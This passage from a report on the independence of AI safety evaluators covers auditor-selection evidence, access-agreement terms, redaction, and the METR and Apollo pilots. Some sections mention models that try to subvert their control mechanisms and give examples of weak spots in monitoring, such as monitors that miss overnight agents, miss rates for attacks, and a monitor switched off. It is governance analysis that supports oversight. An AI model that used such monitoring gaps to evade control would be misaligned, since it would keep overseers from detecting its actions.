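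Italy provides better evidence on the choice of auditor. Mayors there used to choose the auditors of their municipality's budget. A 2011 reform replaced this with a lottery, which began in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares municipalities that had already switched with those that hadn't yet. Since the timing depended on old appointment dates that mayors couldn't change, the comparison is close to an experiment.

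Before the reform, 57% of auditors were reappointed for a second term and 31% lived in the municipality they audited. Both figures then fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities with a randomly chosen auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt and improved their net budget surplus by 8%. They did this without cutting spending, mainly by collecting property tax from more of the people who owed it.

The improvement was larger where the last auditor the mayor chose had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. It also came mostly from places whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Both results fit the idea that hope of reappointment and local friendships had made auditors lenient. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* quotes Vannutelli's conclusion that auditors no longer had a reason to please the mayor to secure "re-appointment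 or higher pay".

One weakness of the Italian study is that, unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody independently re-checked the auditors' reports. Italian municipal auditors also give advice, so budgets could have improved partly because the advice did. The reform also brought in many new auditors, who accounted for most of the effect in small municipalities. But larger municipalities could only receive experienced auditors, and their budgets still improved a good deal.

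Random selection works less well when it sends an assessor who doesn't understand the work. In one version of the paper, Vannutelli reports that the reform helped more where the auditor had more expertise. The reform was also partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their audit committee. AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby against a lottery, so its rules should be hard for them to change.

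### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used its ratings, but in July 1974 it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's, another agency, had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to test whether charging issuers raised S&P's ratings.

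"Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings? Historical Evidence" compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P's caught up.

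After S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. In their summary of *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), Jiang, Stanford and Xie estimated that this reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This makes a conflict of interest the most likely explanation, although the study covers only one agency's switch, half a century ago.

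Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, which studies the same period, argues that issuers should be more willing to share private information with an agency they pay. If so, some of S&P's earlier ratings might have been too low. This matters for AI evaluators, who want more information from developers. But METR got access to Anthropic's internal data without taking payment, so a developer can be willing to share information with an evaluator it doesn't pay.

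The think tank PPI also defends issuer-paid ratings, concluding that they give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often. This shows that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order, but an agency that rated every bond one grade too high would also get the order right. Such lenient grading would be a serious problem in AI, where a developer's safety measures often depend on whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

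More recent studies mostly agree with the historical one. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage securities with consistent results. Duflo and colleagues mention another, which compared an issuer-paid rating agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

### Can reputation keep paid assessors honest?

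Paid assessors have a reason to be accurate if their customers value a trustworthy report. The Gujarat researchers looked for this effect among auditors chosen by the plants they audited, and could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *What Does Reputation Buy?*). The readings from 15 of them were too low on average, and for seven the error was too large to be plausibly due to chance. But a few firms' readings were about right, even though accurate reports could get their customers into trouble.

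An audit firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy charged about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this difference could easily be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm had about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers suspect that cleaner plants hired respected auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

Even if the effect is real, it mostly benefits the plants that least need monitoring. Dirty plants could still hire a lenient auditor, and most auditors were lenient. Similarly, an AI developer with a fairly safe model could gain from a strict evaluator's approval, while one with a dangerous model would choose a more lenient evaluator. But because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, the public could more easily notice one that always avoided strict evaluators.

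Reputation should also matter more when a market has only a few assessors, because each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in theory, but they note that even very concentrated American markets haven't kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight. An evaluator's reputation is therefore a useful extra protection, but a founder shouldn't count on it to replace rules about who chooses and pays the evaluator.

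### Favourable results from honest methods

Drug and device companies pay for many of the studies that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared these studies with ones funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

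Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harm, which was too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

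The sponsored studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Sponsorship must therefore be associated with more favorable results for some reason these measures don't cover.

One possibility is that sponsors choose easier questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded clinical trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be honest and still not reveal that a competitor's drug works better. The same article reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by food companies studied lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, while 10% studied highly processed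 food.

The pattern could also arise without bias, because companies know a lot about their products and may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed. The Cochrane reviewers compared existing studies rather than assigning sponsors at random, so they couldn't fully separate this explanation from bias. The pattern also isn't universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six didn't. Most of the 11 hadn't searched for trials systematically, so they are weak evidence for or against a link.

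The most useful finding for AI is that good methods don't guarantee a neutral result. A developer could ask an evaluator to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not whether it could carry them out. The developer could also provide the model without the software tools that customers will have. The evaluator could then run every test properly and write an accurate report that makes the model look safer than it is. Preventing this requires someone other than the developer to choose the questions and the conditions. Registering a study's plan in advance, as drug researchers often do, would at least show who chose them.

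### Bias without a financial reward

Assessors may also favour the people they work for without dishonest intent. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

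No money depended on the answers, and the auditors had good reason to be careful. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and the consent form's title included "Auditor independence and bias". But the difference between the groups was modest, and when the auditors had to work out the correct figures themselves, it was small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public took part in negotiations over the sale of a company. Each buyer and seller had an agent, who first advised them on the price. The agent then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and could earn $3 if it was close to the value chosen by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents realised that their role had affected them, but greatly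 underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were on average $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for more work from the client. These differences had no clear effect on the private estimates, but each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, every agent got a fixed fee, and the gap between the two sides was similar whether or not the agents had got to know their clients.

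These experiments suggest that a fixed fee, or no fee at all, won't remove every bias. They don't show that payment is harmless, and the evidence from Gujarat is much better on whether it is. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no punishment for fraud, and that agents may have repeated their earlier advice simply to seem consistent.

The agents also began by taking a side, which an evaluator such as METR doesn't do. They are more like an evaluator that tests a safeguard it helped design, as Apollo Research might. Telling people who helped design a safeguard to be objective when they test it probably isn't enough.

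### How much of this applies to AI?

The studies agree fairly well on the direction of the bias, but AI differs from these industries in ways that affect the remedies, most obviously in the number of organisations involved. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 27 audit firms worked at the reformed plants. If each had an equal chance of selection, a plant would get the same auditor twice in a row about 4% of the time. With three qualified AI evaluators, this would happen a third of the time, and more often if conflicts of interest ruled one out.

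Even with only three evaluators, a lottery would be useful because a lenient report wouldn't improve an evaluator's chance of being chosen again. But it couldn't stop evaluators and developers from getting to know each other well. It also wouldn't stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator in other ways, such as by buying its software or hiring its staff, so the limits on those ties would still be necessary.

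AI also has no settled standard for a correct result. The engineering colleges could measure the same chemical in the same pipe, and the law set a limit for it. Two competent AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because one wrote better prompts or gave the model more time. A second evaluator could still repeat a sample of the tests and rescore the answers, which would expose invented data and careless scoring. Adopting Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be riskier, since an evaluator might earn it by copying the other's mistakes.

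Evaluators can be tested on cases built to have a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. It would be difficult to change a factory's pollution for this purpose, but a government institute could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability and give it to several evaluators. Evaluators that missed the ability would need better methods. This would test competence more than honesty, because an evaluator would have no reason to protect the institute's model unless it believed the model came from a customer.

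Access is probably the biggest obstacle to choosing AI evaluators by lottery. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and Italian municipalities had to accept the auditor they were given. Yet around three in ten plants in the Gujarat experiment didn't submit an audit in a given year, some because they thought the rules didn't apply to them. AI developers face much less pressure to let an evaluator in. A lottery, like a pooled fund, would therefore work only if developers had promised to admit whichever evaluator was chosen, on the same terms as any other.

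Despite these differences, the lesson that applies best to AI is that the assessed company shouldn't choose its assessor or decide whether to use it again. Evidence from Gujarat and Italy supports this in very different settings, and AI developers would be no less tempted to use reappointment as leverage over their evaluators. Independent re-checks also look worthwhile, although they will catch less in AI than they did in Gujarat.

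The size of the benefits is much less certain, and so is whether a pooled fund would help if developers still chose the evaluators. The evidence also gives little reason to think that refusing developers' money, as METR does, is enough by itself.

### What about corporate form?

These studies show that the same organisation can behave differently under different incentives, though none compares a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit. Gujarat's audit firms became more accurate at the reformed plants without changing their legal form, and S&P was a company both before and after it started charging issuers. An evaluator with a good legal form could therefore still have a serious problem if developers choose and pay it.

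Neither the Gujarat study nor the Cochrane review shows whether nonprofits make better assessors. In Gujarat, colleges did the re-checks, but the researchers treated the colleges' readings as the truth and didn't test them as they tested the auditors'. The plants also hadn't chosen the colleges, so even accurate readings couldn't be credited to legal form alone. The Cochrane review compares company sponsorship with all other funding, whatever the legal form of the organisation that ran the study.

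The closest evidence is about the assessor's shareholders. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, and two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which these two had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long they had held it. After the 2008 crisis, Moody's employees testified that management had paid more attention to revenue and market share once the company was listed.

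The Moody's study supports the concern about investors who own parts of both an evaluator and a developer, but it doesn't show whether donors who own shares in developers have a similar effect on a nonprofit evaluator. A proper comparison of investor-owned and nonprofit evaluators would require several of each to assess the same models on the same contract terms, and there are probably too few evaluators for that now.

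## Negotiating access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from developers and keeps its staff free of conflicts of interest still sees only what a developer agrees to show it. The two sides set the terms of access in an access agreement, a contract that usually also determines what the evaluator may tell the public.

The table covers the nine terms that do most to protect or weaken an evaluator's independence. Real agreements usually mix weak and strong versions.

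| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer picks the models, questions and period | The evaluator picks the questions and can add more if it finds something unexpected |
| Depth of access | Queries to a nearly finished model | The same systems, records and colleagues that the developer's own risk assessors have |
| Confidentiality | Everything is secret, including the assessment's existence | Only listed kinds of information are secret, and the terms of the work are public |
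| Factual review | The developer comments on wording and conclusions, with no deadline | The developer has a week or two to point out errors, and the evaluator decides what to change |
| Redaction | The developer can remove anything non-public, and readers don't know | The developer can remove only listed kinds of secret, and the evaluator marks each cut |
| Approval right | Nothing appears without the developer's consent | The developer gets advance notice but has no veto |
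| Timing | The developer decides when the work starts and stops | A regular schedule, extra reviews after incidents and a deadline for publication |
| Exit | The developer can leave without the public knowing | The evaluator names any developer that leaves and gives the date |
| Whistleblowing | No protection for evaluators or for staff who talk to them | Both can report wrongdoing, and the developer can't punish staff for answering questions |

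An evaluator that has to accept weak terms can at least make them public. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, provides a checklist for this. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope and methods of the work, the access and resources available, the integrity of the process and any review of the results. But an evaluator can complete the checklist only if its contract allows it to disclose the contract's terms. A founder should therefore insist on that right, even when conceding many other points.

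### What the evaluator gets to see

A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. If the contract covers one model during one month, the evaluator may never learn about a worse model that the developer's staff began using a month later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a good default rule, under which the developer would have to provide any further information the evaluator asked for or give a specific reason for refusing. The developer couldn't refuse simply by pointing to a list that both sides drew up before the work began.

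Most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface much like the one customers use. They can see how a model answers, but not whether anyone at the company responds when the model sets off an alarm. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the developer's internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. This standard is easier to apply than a long list of systems, because evaluators can ask those employees what they use and notice what is missing from their own access.

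Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a competitor. To prevent this, a developer can require evaluators to work on company laptops, log which files they open and ban them from taking copies out of the building. Such strict controls can justify giving evaluators fairly broad access on site. But if evaluators keep their notes on the developer's laptops, the developer may be able to read the notes or lock the evaluators out. The contract should limit who can open the notes or require a neutral third party to keep a copy.

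### Corrections, redactions and vetoes

Suppose a draft report contains this sentence: "The developer's monitoring missed 40% of our test attacks because it ignores agents that run overnight." A right of factual review lets the developer show that the correct figure is 35%. A right to redact lets it remove the detail about overnight agents because that detail could help an attacker. An approval right lets it stop the whole report because the finding is embarrassing.

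A broad enough right to redact works almost like a veto. A developer that can remove any non-public information can remove the 40% figure, since that isn't public either. Amodei has proposed a narrower rule, which Charnock and colleagues largely endorse. Developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

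This would be a big improvement on an unlimited right, although almost any bad news about a company is commercially sensitive in some sense. The two sides could appoint an independent lawyer to settle disputes over redactions within a few days. Whatever the rule, the evaluator should be free to say where it has cut material and whether its conclusions depend on it.

Factual review needs a deadline, since a developer could otherwise keep raising small objections until the report described an obsolete model. If the two sides still disagree at the deadline, the evaluator can publish the developer's objection next to the finding.

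### Who decides when to look

Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable results. A regular schedule stops developers from choosing the timing but gives them time to tidy up before each review. Reviews can also be triggered by events such as a serious incident or a large jump in a model's abilities, but the evaluator then relies on the developer to report them.

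Unannounced visits are normal in food inspection and international nuclear safeguards. They are harder to arrange at an AI developer, which has to vet visitors and prepare their equipment. The developer and the evaluator could complete the vetting and the contract in advance, so that the evaluator could arrive at a day's notice.

The length of a visit also matters. METR and Redwood Research originally agreed to two days on site at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier drafts of their report left questions open, and OpenAI agreed to further visits that brought the total to six days. With a fixed end date and a less cooperative developer, those questions would probably have stayed open.

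### When the three worst performers leave

A silent exit lets a developer see how an assessment is going and leave before publication, without the public ever learning that it took part. This can make an industry look much safer than it is, even if every sentence in the final report is true.

Suppose an evaluator attacks the monitoring systems of ten developers and records the share of attacks that each system misses. The results are 5%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 18%, 22%, 40%, 55% and 65%. The evaluator considers a miss rate above 30% dangerous. The three developers with the worst results read their private reports and withdraw from the evaluation.

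| | All ten developers | The seven in the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attacks missed | 25% | 13% |
| Worst result | 65% | 22% |
| Developers above the 30% danger line | 3 | 0 |

Readers would conclude that every developer tested had adequate monitoring, when three in ten did not. They would also think the average system missed about half as many attacks as it did. More careful testing wouldn't correct either mistake, because the evaluator's measurements were already correct. Readers might even trust the three missing companies too much, assuming the industry's results applied to them.

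The evaluator could reduce the damage by reporting that ten developers started and seven finished. Suspicious readers would then guess that the missing results were bad. They wouldn't be told whose results were missing, but there are so few leading developers that they could often work it out.

Naming the developers that leave would do more, because it would change who wants to leave. If readers assumed that each of the three leavers had the group's average result, 53%, the developer with 40% would look better by staying. The remaining two would then average 60%, so the developer with 55% would also do better to stay. Only the worst performer would have no reason to stay. This reasoning depends on readers treating an exit as bad news, and a developer with a believable excuse, such as a security problem, might still escape suspicion.

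Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise in which a developer can block the findings but the evaluator still publishes the purpose and dates of the assessment. They note that this might encourage more developers to take part, but they recommend guaranteeing that developers can't block findings. Evaluators can also disclose their own withdrawals. Apollo Research says publicly that it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so readers know why there is no result.

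### Whistleblowing and the OpenAI dismissals

A broad confidentiality agreement can deter an evaluator from telling a regulator that it has found something illegal or very dangerous. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve any whistleblowing rights the evaluator has by law. They also suggest a safe harbour, a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

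The contract should also specify where evaluators can take a serious concern before they resort to whistleblowing. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if those fail. They found no such procedure in METR's account of its first embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but if it had refused, METR would have had no formal next step.

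The developer's own staff have more to lose by speaking than evaluators do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the firing on how Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Balesni reported being told in an exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing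 the company's intellectual property.

Neither Korbak nor Balesni thought their contact with evaluators fully explained the dismissals. Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, and Balesni called the dismissals pretextual.

OpenAI's account is very different. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which doesn't describe the breach. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires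 Three Safety Researchers* reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break company policy by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing OpenAI's evidence, and OpenAI said it didn't want to argue about the case in public.

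A clearer access agreement would make such disputes less likely. It could list the employees who may speak to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss, and bar the developer from punishing anyone who stays within those limits. Without written limits, staff have to guess what they can safely say, and the cautious ones will disclose very little.

### METR's terms over the years

METR carried out its early pilots, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, under confidentiality agreements that gave it neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. The evaluators had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, and they couldn't train the model further to see what else it might do. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit.

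In some later arrangements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. The next big change came with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four had a right to approve it. METR followed these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. This included answers to a detailed questionnaire that METR had written.
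2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report, with a statement about the redactions.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft. This was a notice and not a request for approval, though METR made small corrections and added some information in response to comments.

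Until a company approved the first piece of non-public information for the report, it could withdraw without public notice, even after reading METR's private report about it. The report covers four companies, but more may have started, because the terms would have kept any such withdrawal secret.

In a one-sentence redaction statement, METR assures readers that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark those cuts. Readers learn from the statement whether METR thinks its conclusions still stand, but not how much is missing or which company removed the most.

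METR was unusually open about why it accepted these terms. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that this had influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit. The same concern made it reluctant to challenge redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

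These reasons are better than they first sound, because any careful evaluator would leave out a claim it couldn't defend, and METR stands by its conclusions. But METR doesn't mention whether flattering claims had to pass the same test. If they didn't, the report could be too favorable overall even if every claim in it is accurate. Avoiding comparisons also has a drawback, because a company that knows it will look worse than its competitors has a strong reason to improve.

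METR's terms haven't improved steadily since then. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the systems that monitor its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators had no independent right to say that it had.

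This is probably because the researchers saw more sensitive material, including OpenAI's internal code. If so, evaluators may have to accept publishing less in order to see more. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests they can sometimes get better terms. OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR and Redwood could explain how significant the redactions were. A developer that has just had a public failure needs a credible outsider, so evaluators should use that moment to ask for terms they can reuse later.

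### Working inside the developer

Supporters of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer, think testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that models can cause serious harm while the developer is still using them internally, and that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version of a model.

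METR carried out the first such evaluation in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of AI agents. METR reported that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This supports the case for deep access, although the evidence is limited to one evaluator and one willing company.

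Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would then have to publish a plan stating which recommendations it would adopt. They compare permanent placement to practice in nuclear power and banking, where the American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant and a federal bank regulator has permanent staff at the largest banks.

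The comparison has an important weakness, because those inspectors work for the government and the company can't remove them, while an AI evaluator needs the company's permission to be there. A permanent place inside the company also gives the evaluator more to lose by publishing harsh findings. To keep close relationships from influencing the findings, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluator staff who don't work inside the company regularly review the findings. They also warn that the developer's staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't access.

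Embedded evaluators had no common rules, so Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September 2026. These centre on public reports about specific claims.

A developer might claim that its models have never tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use, and the evaluator would test whether that was true. A precise claim makes it harder for either side to obscure the findings in a vague report. But a developer can decline to put forward a claim it expects to fail, so the evaluator needs a say in which claims to test.

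### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. The team will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone could detect them from a model's reasoning.

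The Apollo team will get relevant code and data, training results, and the ability to question intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad.

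Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each report will set out Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

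The most unusual restriction is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds this in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. But if the two weeks fall outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no right to see those logs and would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something relevant to monitoring, but probably not that the system had been off. Disclosing the refusal is much better than silence, and repeated refusals would look bad, but OpenAI would still control whether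 readers learn the most important fact.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). After the October dismissals, an approved list at least gives the people on it some protection, since OpenAI can hardly object to them speaking. But it leaves everyone else less protected, and an employee with a serious concern probably won't raise it with an evaluator who has to notify the employer first.

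Critics argued that these terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot could read its internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could often approve each member of an assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the four organisations published support much of the magazine's criticism. Thezvi welcomed the pilots as a first step but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

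OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Apollo presents the pilot as a step towards broader access. It considers "meta-transparency", its term for the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, essential. This right is the best feature of the deal, because without it outsiders would know far less about what Apollo had to concede.

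The four organisations got different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and thezvi reports that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

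Some of these differences make sense because the four evaluators study different things. But separate negotiations let a developer point to the weakest deal when the next evaluator asks for more. Evaluators could prevent this by agreeing on a few terms that none of them will give up, starting with the right to disclose redactions and an end to silent exits. OpenAI could still choose among them, but it would gain less from choosing the most accommodating one.

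## Standards and laws that require disclosure

A shared standard or a law can set the same minimum terms for every evaluation. But most of the new rules require developers to hire an outside auditor or publish something about their own risks. The evaluator often has no duty to publish its findings and sometimes has no right to.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What becomes public | Who decides on redactions | What independence means | Who enforces it |
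|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, a voluntary standard | Evaluator | Methods, results and conditions of access, when the evaluator reports | Evaluator, after the developer points out confidential material | No payment tied to results, control of the analysis, no assessors with shares in the developer | Nobody, apart from the effect on reputation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | A summary and a redacted copy of a yearly audit | Developer, on listed grounds | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and no payment depends on the result | State attorney general |
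| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Summaries of risk reports, where necessary | Developer | Qualified outsiders, whom the developer appoints | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Summaries of risk assessments, including how far outsiders took part | Developer, on listed grounds | No test, because neither law requires an outside audit | State attorneys general |
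| White House Accord | Developers that sign | No public report | Not applicable | An "independent external auditor" | Nobody |

### AEF-1, a standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, released AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the forum's eight founding members, and says the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

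SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published a guide to how it complies. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. It tells readers which versions it tested and whether its access was good enough. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, although it sometimes charges for-profit companies for the cost of an assessment. It keeps control of the methods, the analysis and the wording of its public reports.

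Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't use this to hide a bad result. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the omission affects its conclusions. AEF-1 also covers personal conflicts of interest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that assessors should step aside if they or a close relative directly own shares in the company.

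AEF-1's rules are stricter than most of the contracts evaluators have signed, but they don't seem to require evaluators to publish. SecureBio lists publishing its own report as a practice it follows in addition to AEF-1, and only "where public disclosure is appropriate". An evaluator could apparently meet the standard without publishing every assessment, as long as the reports it did release were honest about their methods and limits.

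A voluntary standard also can't make a developer agree to anything. METR is a founding member of the forum, yet in the summer of 2026 it accepted terms at OpenAI that gave it no independent right to disclose redactions. It is unclear whether that review counted as an evaluation under AEF-1, and the forum could usefully settle such questions in public. Adan and colleagues, who used AEF-1 as a yardstick, also found that it fits joint tests by governments less well because it was designed for outside assessments of developers' systems.

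*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes another voluntary standard, which covers what developers report about their own tests. Developers would disclose what each test of dangerous capabilities measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The first version covers chemical and biological risks. The standard would make system cards easier to check, but it wouldn't give outsiders any access.

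### Illinois' compulsory audits

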